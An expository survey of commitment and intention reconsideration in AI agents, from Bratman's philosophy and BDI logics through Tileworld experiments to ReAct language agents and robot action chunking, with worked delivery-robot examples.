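# Commitment to a plan in AI systems, and why it can resist contrary evidence

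## What commitment to a plan is, and when it becomes rigidity

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or robot that chooses actions to reach a goal. When the goal takes many actions, the agent usually commits to a plan, which means it works through the plan for a while without comparing it with the alternatives again. Agents need commitment because comparing every option before every action takes too much time, and an agent that tried could turn back and forth between two routes and finish neither. Commitment becomes rigidity when it persists after evidence has shown that the benefit of changing plans outweighs the time and resources needed to reconsider and switch. Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosophy of action, where philosophers in the 1980s asked why people form intentions. Researchers have since applied it to planning programs, robots and agents built on language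 models.

A delivery robot on its way to a room can illustrate most of the terms. The state is the situation at a given moment, including where the robot is, which doors are open and how much charge the battery holds. An action, such as one step along a corridor, changes the state. A plan is a sequence of actions chosen in advance, such as ten steps east through a door. Lecture slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) describe a planner as a component that takes a goal, the state of the environment and the available actions, and returns a plan. Their example is STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson developed in 1971 and which the robot Shakey used. The trajectory is the sequence of states and actions the robot actually goes through, and it departs from the plan if the door is locked. An observation is information that reaches the robot through a camera or a message, such as the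 fact that the door is locked. The robot may then replan, which means making a new plan from its current state.

An agent can reconsider a plan without changing it. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani separates the question of when an agent should reopen a settled intention from the question of how it should revise its plans if it then chooses differently. For example, a robot can reopen its choice of route, compare the alternatives, and keep the old one. Reconsidering used computation but did not change the robot's path, so an observer who sees only its steps cannot tell it from a robot that never reconsidered.

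### Why an agent has intentions at all

The philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) treated intentions as elements of partial plans, which organise a person's activities over time and with other people. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), he gave two reasons for deciding in advance. Deliberation takes time, so it helps to decide what to do later while there is time to think. People also need to coordinate with others and across their own projects, which they can do only if their present decisions are a fair guide to what they will do later.

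An intention also filters out options before the agent weighs them. In Bratman's example, he plans to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening and must work out how to get to the airport. He rules out the afternoon limousine because he has arranged to meet an old friend then. That leaves a cab and a bus, and he compares only those two for speed, convenience and cost.

Plans work only if intentions are stable. Donald Davidson had compared an intention to an interim report, a judgement that loses its force once the view behind it turns out to be wrong. Bratman thought this was incomplete. On his account, not reconsidering is the default, and it can be reasonable to act on an earlier intention even if one would have dropped it after stopping to think. Some new information does require reconsideration, above all the discovery that the intended act is impossible, while other information, such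 as a further reason in favour of the act, does not. The hard cases lie in between, such as when theatre tickets cost more than expected or a string quartet turns out to be playing nearby.

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned the account into a design for a machine. A compatibility filter discards options that conflict with existing plans, and an override sets the conditions under which a conflicting option is considered anyway. The paper's example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment and sets out to replace the picture tube of a faulty display. If Rosie arrives and finds only that someone has turned the contrast off, turning it up conflicts with the plan, but it is so much cheaper than replacing the tube that the override should allow Rosie to consider it. If Rosie instead finds a spare tube slightly better than the one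 it brought, it should consider the spare if the comparison is quick, but ignore it if the comparison would delay other important work, even though the spare is better.

### The belief-desire-intention loop

Engineers call designs of this kind belief-desire-intention (BDI) architectures. The terms sound psychological, but Georgeff, Pell and colleagues point out in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency* that a belief may be a variable or database entry that represents the state of the world, a goal may be a record of a desired end state, and an intention may be a running process that feedback can interrupt.

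Schut and Wooldridge (2001), in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, print the control loop in twenty lines. The agent starts with some beliefs, some intentions and an empty plan, and then repeats the same cycle:

1. It takes in the next observation and updates its beliefs.
2. It runs a function named "reconsider", which returns true or false.
3. If the result is true, it generates options, filters them into a set of intentions, and checks whether the current plan still suits those intentions and beliefs. If the plan does not, it makes a new one.
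4. It carries out the first action of the plan, removes that action from the list, and returns to the top.

The agent checks its plan only when "reconsider" returns true. When the function returns false, the agent still updates its beliefs, but it takes the next planned step regardless of them. A robot built this way can register that the door ahead is locked and keep walking towards it. Better perception would not help, because the robot already believes the door is locked but does not check its plan against that belief.

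Schut and Wooldridge want the function to return true when deliberation would change the agent's intentions, and false otherwise. This is difficult because an agent that knew for certain whether deliberating would change its mind would have little left to deliberate about. Cariani argues that the override is useful only if it takes fewer resources than deliberation, so it can at best predict the outcome of deliberation imperfectly.

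### The locked door

A small example puts numbers on the evidence, the change and the cost in the definition of rigidity. The robot's planned route has 10 steps left, and a detour from where it stands takes 16. The door on the planned route is 8 steps ahead, and the robot can be certain whether the door is locked only by walking up to it. If it is locked, the robot walks 8 steps there, 8 back and 16 on the detour, for a total of 32.

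Let *p* be the probability that the door is locked, given everything the robot has observed. Continuing then costs, on average,

10(1 − *p*) + 32*p* = 10 + 22*p* steps.

The detour takes 16 steps whatever the state of the door, so switching is better once 10 + 22*p* exceeds 16, which happens when *p* exceeds 6/22, or about 0.27. If reconsidering takes as long as 3 steps, switching takes the equivalent of 19 steps, and the threshold rises to 9/22, or about 0.41.

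| Probability that the door is locked | Continue without reconsidering | Reconsider, then take the better route | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11.1 steps | 14.1 (keeps the route) | Sound commitment |
| 0.35 | 17.7 steps | 19 (takes the detour) | Sound commitment, although the detour is shorter |
| 0.60 | 23.2 steps | 19 (takes the detour) | Rigidity |

In the middle row, a fresh look would lead the robot to choose differently, but the gain would not justify the effort of looking. Bratman calls this a "would-change" case that is not "worth it". A critic who compares only the two routes will wrongly call that robot stubborn. In the bottom row, the gain does justify the effort, so a robot that walks on without reconsidering is rigid.

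The threshold also moves as the robot walks. After four steps towards the door, continuing takes an expected 6 + 22*p* steps, while the detour takes 20 because the robot first has to walk back. At *p* = 0.6, continuing takes an expected 19.2 steps, so evidence that would have justified the detour at the start no longer does. The steps already taken matter only because they have brought the finish nearer and put the alternative further away. Anyone who wants to show that an agent sticks to a plan because of past effort first has to rule out the possibility that continuing is now the shorter option.

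Coordination with others adds a penalty for switching plans. Suppose a second robot is waiting behind the door to take over the parcel, and rerouting would waste time worth 5 steps. Taking the detour at once is then equivalent to 21 steps, and continuing is equivalent to 10 + 27*p*, since a robot that finds the door locked also has to reroute. Even if reconsidering adds no steps, the threshold rises from 6/22 to 11/27, or about 0.41. Bratman makes the same point about people. An agent's earlier intentions become tied to other plans, so reopening one means checking the rest.

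One rigid decision does not show that the design behind it is bad. Bratman and colleagues hold that no override can be right every time, and that tuning it to miss fewer worthwhile changes also makes the agent stop to reconsider more often for no benefit. If a robot seldom encounters a *p* of 0.6, a rule that ignores most signs of locked doors may be the best one available, even if it occasionally produces a rigid decision. Bratman judges habits of reconsideration by their long-run effects. He makes one exception for people, who must reconsider when it is obvious to them that a change would be worth the trouble, unless there is special reason to distrust that judgement.

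Edward McClennen disputed the exception with a version of a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, truly intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon and is able to carry out that plan. The toxin causes sickness but not death, and the money arrives in the morning, before the toxin is due to be drunk. A person who reopens every plan once its point is gone will foresee not drinking, and therefore cannot form the intention that would win the money. McClennen concluded that one should be resolute and drink. Bratman rejected this for reflective people, but conjectured that the designer of a machine is in a different position and may build in whatever strategy works best over the long run, with or without the exception. That seems right, and it limits what the table can settle, because the table grades single choices in a case where nobody rewards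 the robot for being predictable.

### What the robot can be committed to

People say of quite different agents that they "stick to the plan", and the robot can be stuck in at least four ways.

An agent can keep its goal while changing its plan. A robot that takes a detour around a locked door has changed its route but is still heading for the same destination. Slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2016) treat this as a normal part of having an intention. If a first attempt fails, then other things being equal, the agent tries another plan for the same end. Georgeff and colleagues add that agents need to remember their goals to recover from failure. A traveller can cope with a missed train by remembering the destination, but a conventional program runs each task with no record of its purpose, so it cannot recover unless a programmer foresaw the failure. Keeping a goal is a fault only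 when the goal has become unreachable or pointless, and formal theories of agents include rules for dropping such goals.

It can hold on to the plan, which is the case in the table.

The robot can also hold on to an interpretation of the evidence. Suppose a red lamp lights up over the door, which could mean that the door is locked or that someone is cleaning behind it. The robot settles on cleaning, leaves *p* at 0.05, does the sum correctly, and walks on. Although every later step of its reasoning is sound, the robot is still rigid if further signs have made it much more likely that the door is locked. The *p* in the definition therefore has to be the probability that the observations support, which may differ from the robot's stored figure. Otherwise an agent could avoid counting as rigid by never updating anything.

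Finally, the robot can be committed to its next few actions. Some controllers send the motors a block of movements and use no new observations until the block ends. Such a robot may be ready to change its route and still walk five steps after the lamp turns red. A shorter block fixes this, but it would not help a robot that has misread the lamp.

Two other failures look like rigidity from outside, and one is ignorance. If the door is locked but no sign of it has reached the robot, *p* is still 0.05, and walking on is the right choice even though it turns out badly. Computer scientists study this situation as the Canadian Traveller Problem, in which a traveller crosses a network where some roads may be blocked. *Path Finding under Uncertainty through Probabilistic Inference* (2015) describes a version in which the probabilities of blockage are known. The traveller learns the state of a road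 only on reaching one of its ends, and wants a policy with the shortest expected distance. This problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory, so nobody expects an agent to compute the best policy exactly for large networks. *Tight asymptotic competitive ratio for the Canadian Traveller Problem on unit-weighted grids* (2026) instead compares the distance travelled with the distance the traveller would have covered knowing every blockage in advance. By that measure, the robot that meets a locked door has walked 32 steps when 16 would have been enough, a ratio of two. The ratio reflects only the extra distance walked, so it is the same whether the robot ignored a warning or never had one.

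The other is incapacity. If there is no detour, a robot that tries the door at *p* = 0.6 has nothing better to do unless it gives up the goal. The same is true in practice if a detour exists but the robot's planner cannot find it, because the robot cannot choose a route it hasn't found.

An experimenter can tell ignorance, incapacity and rigidity apart by giving the robot what it might be missing. An ignorant robot changes course once it gets the message about the door, and an incapable one does so once it gets a map showing the detour. A rigid robot keeps to its original route even when it has both. Many reports of stubborn agents leave out this control, which makes a failure to change course hard to interpret.

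### Plans made of text

In an agent built on a language model, the plan and the evidence are both text. A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Each new token depends on the text before it, called the prefix. The software usually doesn't go back and erase tokens. If the model has written "the east door is the way in", it can then write that this was wrong, but the original sentence stays in the prefix.

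A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. It lets the model work in steps, because each sentence can use results written in earlier ones. The model can also settle on an answer or a plan early in this reasoning.

A model needs tools to act in the world, and a common way to connect them is ReAct, short for "reason and act", which *ReAct* (2022) introduced. The agent alternates between a thought, an action and an observation. *ReAct* defines the thought as an action in the space of language that has no effect on the external environment and so returns no observation. The thought does change the context, which is the text from which the model goes on writing. As *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) describes, the agent adds the thought to the context, takes an action such as a tool call, and receives the result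 as the observation. The cycle repeats until the model issues a special action that delivers the final answer, or until it reaches a limit on the number of rounds. A ReAct agent steering the delivery robot might write that the room lies beyond the east door, send the command to move, and receive a report that a red lamp is on, which it can use in its next thought.

Alternating thoughts with actions is attractive because a chain of thought written in full before the first action has no observations to draw on. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) questions how much the alternation itself contributes. It proposes testing this by gathering the guidance spread over the many thoughts in the prompt's worked examples into a single thought placed right after the task.

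Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, maps the older scheme onto these systems. Beliefs correspond to the agent's memory and its record of the world, desires to goals and constraints, and intentions to active plans and queued tool calls. He recommends a guarded pipeline around the model, which proceeds step by step unless a trigger fires, such as new evidence, a failed precondition or a risk above its limit. A bare ReAct loop has no separate "reconsider" function and no plan stored apart from the text, so the choice of route comes up again only if the model happens to write a thought that reopens it. The observation about the lamp and the earlier sentence about the east door are both in the context every time, and the next thought depends on both.

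## Rules for keeping or dropping a goal

The BDI loop does not specify when "reconsider" should return true. One way to decide this is to list the conditions under which an agent may drop a goal and have it keep pursuing the goal otherwise. *Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) gives such a list, and much of the later work on the logic of agents builds on it.

### The persistent goal

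Let φ be a statement the agent wants to make true, such as "the parcel is in the room". Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restate Cohen and Levesque's definition clause by clause. An agent has a persistent goal that φ when it meets three conditions:

1. It has chosen that φ will be true later.
2. It believes that φ is false now.
3. It will not give up the choice until it believes either that φ is true or that φ will never be true.

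In symbols:

P-GOAL(φ) ≡ CHOOSE(LATER φ) ∧ BEL(¬φ) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(φ) ∨ BEL(□¬φ), ¬CHOOSE(LATER φ))

Here □ means "always", and BEFORE(*A*, *B*) means that *A* comes true before *B* does, if *B* ever does. The first two conditions describe any goal the agent has yet to achieve, and the third adds the commitment. Cohen and Levesque call such an agent fanatical. Expense, danger and a better use of its time are not grounds for stopping.

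Even a fanatical agent must give up a goal φ once it believes φ will never be true, because in this logic an agent can choose only futures it believes possible.

*Intention Is Choice with Commitment* opens with faulty versions of a household robot called Willie. The first agrees to fetch a beer and then does something else. An agent with a persistent goal could not do this, because the beer has not been delivered and could still be fetched. The manufacturer makes the next version more committed, and it brings the beer even though its owner has since said not to bother, as a persistent goal requires. The relativised version of the definition therefore also lets the agent drop the goal when it believes that some specified condition holds, such as that the owner no longer wants the beer. The designer has to specify this condition in advance, so it does not cover reasons that nobody anticipated.

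In the last Willie example, the robot is sent for the only remaining bottle of beer, smashes it and leaves. Smashing the bottle makes the goal impossible, so the rule "stop when the goal is achieved or impossible" would, on its own, allow this. The first condition of the full definition rules it out, because as long as the robot chooses that the beer will arrive, it cannot consistently choose an act that it believes will prevent the beer from arriving.

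### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) wanted to compare several degrees of commitment in one logic. They picture the future as a tree that branches wherever the agent can act in different ways or an action can succeed or fail. An agent that does not know which situation it is in considers several trees possible and believes whatever is true in all of them. A statement is "optional" if it holds on at least one path through a tree and "inevitable" if it holds on every path. The symbol ◇ means "eventually", and *A* U *B* means that *A* holds until *B* does, or forever if *B* never does.

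Let *I* stand for INTEND(inevitable ◇φ), the intention that φ should come true whatever happens. Each strategy says how long *I* has to last.

- A blindly committed agent keeps the intention until it believes φ: *I* → inevitable(*I* U BEL(φ)).
- A single-minded agent keeps it until it believes φ or no longer believes φ to be an option: *I* → inevitable(*I* U [BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ)]).
- An open-minded agent keeps it until it believes φ or no longer has φ as a goal: *I* → inevitable(*I* U [BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ)]).

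Suppose the delivery robot sets out with the intention that the parcel should reach the room, and four messages arrive on the way.

| News | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The east door is locked, but there is a detour | Keeps the goal | Keeps the goal | Keeps the goal |
| The recipient has cancelled the order | Keeps the goal | Keeps the goal | Lets go |
| There is only one chance in a hundred that any route is open | Keeps the goal | Depends on the wording of the rule | Already released |
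| Builders have sealed the room for good | Keeps the goal | Lets go | Already released |

The open-minded robot drops its intention at the second message only if the cancellation removes the goal. Rao and Georgeff's rule ties the intention to the goal but has no condition for dropping the goal, so some other part of the robot has to make the goal depend on whether the recipient still wants the delivery.

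In Rao and Georgeff's logic, blind commitment distorts what an agent believes as well as what it does. They assume that no agent keeps an intention forever, and a blindly committed agent can drop one only by coming to believe that it has succeeded. They can therefore prove that it will inevitably come to believe this. If the room is sealed, the belief is false. Their axioms also let an agent intend only what it believes to be an option, so the blind robot can keep its intention only if it never accepts the message about the builders.

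The statement φ can describe an action as well as a result, so an agent may have one strategy for its means and another for its ends. Rao and Georgeff single out the agent that is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. It can change its goal, but once it has chosen how to reach it, it does not reconsider. A robot committed to its route in this way would give it up only if it believed the route was impossible, so it would keep walking towards the east door even at a 99% probability that the door is locked. By the calculations in the previous section, that takes an expected 31.8 steps, compared with 19 for reconsidering and taking the detour.

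### One chance in a hundred

All these rules handle the third message in the table poorly because they treat belief as all or nothing. Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, the robot may stop only when it believes the parcel will never arrive. A robot that gives delivery a 1% chance does not believe this, so it must go on.

Rao and Georgeff's formula for single-minded commitment releases an agent that has stopped believing that the goal is an option. The agent does not have to believe the goal impossible, though people often summarise the rule that way. Suppose the robot considers a hundred situations possible and there is an open route in only one of them. An agent believes only what holds in all the situations it considers possible, so the robot does not believe that delivery is an option, and the formula releases it. The formula would also release the robot if there were an open route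 in ninety-nine of the hundred, so it treats a 1% chance the same as a 99% chance.

Whether the robot keeps trying also depends on where its uncertainty lies. If it knows that the lock is worn and gives way once in a hundred attempts, every tree it considers has a branch in which delivery succeeds, so delivery remains an option and the single-minded robot keeps trying. Rao and Georgeff equate Cohen and Levesque's fanatical agent with a single-minded agent whose beliefs are true, but the two differ when the robot is unsure which situation it is in.

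A rule that used probabilities could distinguish these cases. Rao and Georgeff (2013), in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, attach a probability to each situation the agent considers possible and a payoff to each path it might take. Their example is Phil, a member of the House of Representatives who is sure of re-election but could stand for the Senate. Keeping the House seat is worth 200, winning the Senate race 300 and losing it 100. If we ignore the opinion poll he could also commission, standing for the Senate is the better choice when his chance of winning exceeds one half. The paper uses such comparisons to form intentions. The same numbers could support a rule for dropping intentions, but the rule would need a threshold that depends on the alternatives and on what the agent would lose by switching.

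### Filtering new options

The rules so far concern a goal the agent already has, while the compatibility filter in Bratman, Israel and Pollack's architecture screens new options against existing plans. Even when an override lets a conflicting option through, the old plan stays in place while the agent deliberates, and the agent may decide to keep it.

Creel and colleagues show that the logic of persistent goals contains a version of the filter. Suppose an agent intends to do *b* and always believes that doing *a* would make *b* impossible for good. It cannot then intend to do *a* followed by *b*, because it would have to believe both that *b* will happen and that it never will. Their proof has no counterpart to the override. To take the conflicting option, the agent would first have to drop its goal, which it may do only once the goal is achieved or impossible.

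When the repair robot Rosie finds the contrast turned down, what it does without an override depends on how the designer worded its persistent goal. If the goal is to have replaced the picture tube, Rosie must replace the tube, since doing so is still possible. If the goal is a working display, turning up the contrast achieves it and the commitment ends. An override lets Rosie consider the cheaper repair under either wording.

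### Singh's objections

In 1992 Munindar Singh published three objections to Cohen and Levesque's theory, which Creel and colleagues report and try to answer. The most serious concerns a theorem linking persistent goals to results. Cohen and Levesque assume that no agent pursues a goal forever, so an agent must eventually drop a persistent goal. By the third condition, it must by then have believed either that φ was true or that φ would never be true. If it never believed the latter, and is right whenever it believes φ, then φ must have come true. This argument doesn't require the agent to act, so it implies that the parcel will arrive even if the robot stays in its charging dock, provided the premises hold.

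Rao and Georgeff admit the same defect in their own first theorems, which never use the axiom that connects intending with acting. They then prove another result for a single-minded agent that performs only intended actions and keeps its beliefs about the goal while pursuing it. Creel and colleagues instead assume that agents do not put things off indefinitely. Under this assumption, an agent that never comes to believe its goal is impossible must at some point have a plan for reaching it and believe it is carrying out that plan.

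Singh also pointed out that, under the theory, an agent could not intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. An intention to act is a persistent goal to have done the action, and an agent can have a persistent goal only if it believes the goal has not yet been met. A lumberjack who has just swung his axe has already met the goal, so he cannot intend to swing again. Creel and colleagues reply that people intend actions for their outcomes, and each swing is meant to make a deeper cut. This works for the axe, and for an alarm rung twice to warn whoever is in earshot each time, but the theory then needs a new outcome for every repetition.

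The remaining objection is that an agent could not pursue two intentions at once unless it knew beforehand how to interleave their steps. Creel and colleagues answer by separating a weak intention, which needs no complete plan, from a strong one, which includes a plan the agent believes it is now carrying out. The agent may change its mind about that plan at any time, but not about the goal, because both kinds of intention contain the persistent goal with its third condition unchanged. Their revision makes the logic more coherent, but the agent is still as fanatical as before.

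### Commitment to a time

A single-minded agent has no reason to drop a goal it can still achieve eventually, even if it has missed the deadline. A robot meant to buy food for dinner at seven would keep that goal after the shop closed, because it could still buy the food later. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) makes this point with the robot Bobby, a successor to Willie. One version of Bobby abandons each task when someone gives it another. An updated version leaves shopping until the last moment, is delayed by an open bridge, and arrives after the shop has closed. A further update can schedule its tasks but cannot reschedule them, so there is no dinner when three hours of cleaning run into the time set for shopping.

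The paper's remedy is to store each intention as a pair (*a*, *t*), an action and the time at which the agent will do it. The agent stays committed to its intended actions as long as they are coherent with its beliefs, meaning that it believes it could carry out all of them together. It treats the preconditions of an action as assumptions. Bobby may plan to cook for guests without knowing that they will come, but it must drop the plan once it believes that they won't. Dropping one intention can require dropping others. If Bobby learns that it has too little money for food, it drops the intention to buy food, then the belief that it will be able to cook, and then anything that depended on that belief.

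Coherence is a weak test, as van Zee and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and cleaning equipment at time 2, but does not have enough money for both. The two intentions are still coherent if there is a bank that Bobby could rob at time 1. If robbing it is the only way to pay for both, the logic may conclude that Bobby will do so, even if Bobby would strongly prefer not to. The test also has the problem of all-or-nothing belief. If Bobby thinks there is a 1% chance that its guests will turn up, it does not yet believe that they will stay away.

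### Measuring intention from behaviour

All these rules refer to what is stored inside the agent, but someone investigating an accident may have evidence only of its behaviour. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) proposes two measures for agents in a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities. Agency is the difference between the highest and lowest probabilities that the agent could have given an outcome through its choices. The intention quotient measures where the agent's actual behaviour falls in that range, from 0 if it makes the outcome as unlikely as possible to 1 if it makes it as likely as possible. If the delivery robot could have made delivery anywhere from 10% to 90% likely and acted so as to make it 70% likely, its agency is 0.8 and its intention quotient is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

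Cano Córdoba intends the measures for retrospective analysis, to help determine responsibility after an autonomous system has caused harm. They could also help detect when a system keeps a goal that no longer serves its purpose. If a robot's quotient for delivery stays near 1 after the recipient has cancelled, the robot is behaving as though it still had the goal. But a robot with another errand in the same room would score just as high, so the quotient alone cannot identify the goal.

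### What language-model frameworks inherited

Developers usually build language-model agents on a framework, which is software that stores the agent's state, runs its tools and controls what happens between calls to the model. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) examines how many of the older control mechanisms such software contains. It reviews work up to July 2026 and compares ten historical architectures, including BDI, with eight general frameworks and forty-two specialised systems.

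Fan and Lan find that the general frameworks offer many ways to store and interrupt a task. LangGraph can save a checkpoint, pause and resume, and the OpenAI Agents SDK supports approvals, cancellation and handoffs from one agent to another. But these interfaces do not determine when an agent should keep an intention after the model's next output. A handoff passes on the work without recording why the commitment still holds or what would justify dropping it. Fan and Lan observe that frameworks often leave such decisions to the application's own code or to another call to the model.

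That leaves large gaps compared with the release conditions in this section. In a bare ReAct loop, the goal counts as achieved when the model issues its final answer, with no test beyond the model's own output. A limit on the number of rounds ends the run without any judgement about whether the goal was possible. Cancellation lets a person stop Willie from bringing an unwanted beer, but the framework does not link the task to the owner's wish, so it does not end the task on its own when the owner no longer wants the beer.

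Some specialised systems come closer. Fan and Lan grade each mechanism from D0, a mere resemblance, to D4, where experience changes how the mechanism works in future. The best BDI cases reach D3, where an explicit trigger changes what the agent does. Hybrids of BDI and language models keep beliefs, goals and plans as separate structures, though only within particular domains. Cognitive Control Architecture compares the agent's actions with a graph of its intended actions and invokes an adjudicator when they diverge, but it is designed for security. Devil's Advocate prompts the model to reflect and backtrack, but keeps no lasting record of the intention. One person assigned the grades, and Fan and Lan call them provisional. Each grade reflects the most developed example they found, so it does not show how common the mechanism is.

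According to Fan and Lan, no system they reviewed has a general mechanism that can continue, reconsider, delegate, suspend and abandon a goal and has the authority to change the method without changing the goal. They propose storing a record of the goal, the reason for it, the plan, the conditions for continuing and the events that should trigger reconsideration. The language model would suggest the next move, and a separate governor would decide whether to allow it. They warn that writing the conditions down is not enough, because the meaning of a condition in ordinary language depends on how a later call to the model interprets it. The proposal is untested, and they would consider it a failure if it produced stale commitments, oscillation between goals or premature stopping.

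## How many steps to execute before choosing again

Release conditions specify which news should end a commitment. A simpler way to control commitment is to fix the execution horizon, the number of actions an agent carries out before it chooses again. A delivery robot with an execution horizon of 1 replans after every step, while one with a horizon of 10 takes ten steps before replanning. A longer horizon saves planning time but delays the robot's use of what it observes on the way, so the best value should depend on how long planning takes and how fast the world changes. Experiments with simulated agents, robot arms and language models partly confirm this, but they also show that a long horizon can help even when planning takes no time.

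### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated robot and world, both with settings that an experimenter can adjust. The robot moves tiles around a grid to fill holes, while objects appear and disappear. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best strategy for deciding when to reason to depend largely on the environment, and researchers could test this in Tileworld by changing one setting at a time.

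Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified version of Tileworld in which the agent scores by reaching holes before they vanish. They measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the maximum available. A bold agent finished its whole plan before choosing again, a cautious agent chose again after every step, and a third agent did so after every four steps. Kinny and Georgeff also varied how long planning took and how fast the world changed.

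In their experiments, cautious agents matched or beat bold ones in fast-changing worlds only when planning took little time and commitment was blind, meaning that an agent followed its plan regardless of what happened until it was due to choose again. When agents replanned whenever their target hole vanished, the bold agent did better at every rate of change tested. The usual summary, that bold agents do better in slowly changing worlds and cautious agents do better in fast-changing ones, is therefore true of only some of the experiments.

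A made-up example shows why this one trigger matters so much. The target hole is 12 steps away, and making a plan takes as long as walking 2 steps. The middle columns of the table cover the case where the hole stays where it is, and the last two cover the case where it vanishes just after the third step.

| Agent | Plans made | Time to reach the hole | Steps wasted if commitment is blind | Steps wasted if the agent replans when the hole vanishes |
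|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 1 | 14 | 9 | 0 |
| Every four steps | 3 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Cautious | 12 | 36 | 0 | 0 |

If planning took no time, all three agents would reach the hole in 12 steps, and the blind bold agent's only disadvantage would be that it walks to holes that have disappeared. The trigger removes that disadvantage without adding any plans when the hole remains. The cautious agent can still notice a better hole on the way, but this was not enough to make it perform better in the conditions Kinny and Georgeff tested.

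Kinny and Georgeff also tried replanning every time a new hole appeared, and this was mostly worse than blind commitment. A likely reason is that most new holes are no better than the current target, so the agent often spends time replanning without changing its route. But when the target disappears, the current plan is always worthless. An agent can therefore do well with a long execution horizon if the few events that interrupt it usually call for a different plan.

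In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the comparison in a more complicated Tileworld. The original had only one kind of goal and gave the same score for a hole however the agent filled it, so the agent had little to deliberate about. In the new version, the agent has to refuel, and it burns fuel faster the more tiles it carries. It can build stockpiles as well as fill holes, and it scores more for a tile whose shape matches the hole.

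Pollack varied the strength of the agent's compatibility filter instead of setting a number of steps. Her most committed agent seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan, while the least committed one interrupted its actions to weigh every change it perceived. She tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of 80,000 clock ticks for each combination. A tick is the time the agent takes to move one unit of distance.

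Commitment generally improved effectiveness. As the world changed faster, the most committed agents' advantage over the least committed grew, peaked, and then shrank, but they never did worse. Pollack explains this pattern by two effects that both strengthen with the rate of change. Unnecessary deliberation does more harm in a faster world because there are more options to consider and less time to consider them. Missing an opportunity also does more harm because the agent completes a smaller share of the available tasks and needs each one more.

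The gap was not statistically significant in the slowest or the fastest world. In the slowest, scores varied a great deal from trial to trial because an agent could sometimes finish every task. In the fastest, both agents completed so few tasks that there was little room for a difference. The experiment therefore provides good evidence for commitment at intermediate speeds but little evidence about the extremes, including the very fast worlds where people expect caution to work better.

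### Blocks of actions in robots

Many robots learn manipulation tasks by imitation. A person steers the robot's arm through a task a few hundred times, and training on these demonstrations produces a policy, a program that takes in recent observations and outputs actions. In action chunking, the policy outputs a block of future actions, and the robot carries out all or part of the block before running the policy again. This is called open-loop execution because the robot ignores new observations until it finishes those actions. In closed-loop execution, the robot uses the latest observation to choose each action.

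A common setting is to predict 16 actions and execute 8, according to *Improving Generative Behavior Cloning via Self-Guidance and Adaptive Chunking* (So, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Some policies execute 50 or more.

Real robots execute long blocks partly because a policy takes time to compute, much as in Tileworld. But Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, point out that simulators usually stop the physics while the policy computes. Choosing again then takes no simulated time, yet longer blocks still improve the simulated robot's success rate, up to a point. In other kinds of robot control, such as reinforcement learning, the best systems replan as fast as they can.

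In *Bidirectional Decoding*, Liu, Hamid and colleagues (2024) attribute the benefit of executing several actions before choosing again to consistency. Suppose some demonstrators reach for a moving trolley with the left hand and others with the right. The policy learns that both are possible and picks one at random. If it picks again at every step, the robot may jitter between the two. If it picks a whole block of actions at once, the robot follows one approach at least until the block ends. The drawback is that the trolley may move before the policy chooses again.

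#### The consistency–reactivity inequalities

Liu and colleagues compare two policies that take in the same number of past observations but execute blocks of different lengths. They look at the last action of a block, when the policy's information is oldest. For that action, the policy with the shorter block has used some recent states that the other has not, while the policy with the longer block, which chose the action earlier, has used some earlier states that the other's input no longer includes.

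Let Δ be the lowest expected error the longer-block policy can achieve in imitating the demonstrator, minus the lowest expected error of the shorter-block policy. A positive Δ means that the longer block is worse. Liu and colleagues prove that

α_f − ε_b(1 − *B*) ≤ Δ ≤ ε_f(1 − *F*) − α_b.

Here α_f is the value of observing the recent states, and α_b is the value of observing the earlier ones. ε_f and ε_b are the largest errors that can result from wrongly guessing the missing recent or earlier states. *F* and *B* are products of probabilities that measure how reliably a policy can infer those missing states. Inferring recent states means predicting forwards from actions the policy has already chosen, which is usually easier than working backwards to earlier states.

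The inequality has opposite consequences in two kinds of environment. In the first, there is no randomness and the policy has learned accurately what its actions do. It can then infer the recent states without observing them, so *F* is 1 and the right-hand side becomes −α_b. If the demonstrator's action depends on something that happened earlier, and the demonstrations contain varied strategies, the longer block is strictly better.

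Suppose that the environment is noisy, so the policy cannot predict the recent states, and that the distant past has little effect on the right action. Then ε_b is small, the left-hand side is close to α_f, and the shorter block is better if the demonstrator's action depends on the recent states. The same can happen without noise if the policy has learned the environment's dynamics badly.

This proves that no single horizon is best everywhere. In intermediate cases, the lower bound can be negative and the upper bound positive, in which case the inequality does not determine which policy is better. The inequality also concerns how closely a policy imitates the demonstrator, which is related to task success but not the same.

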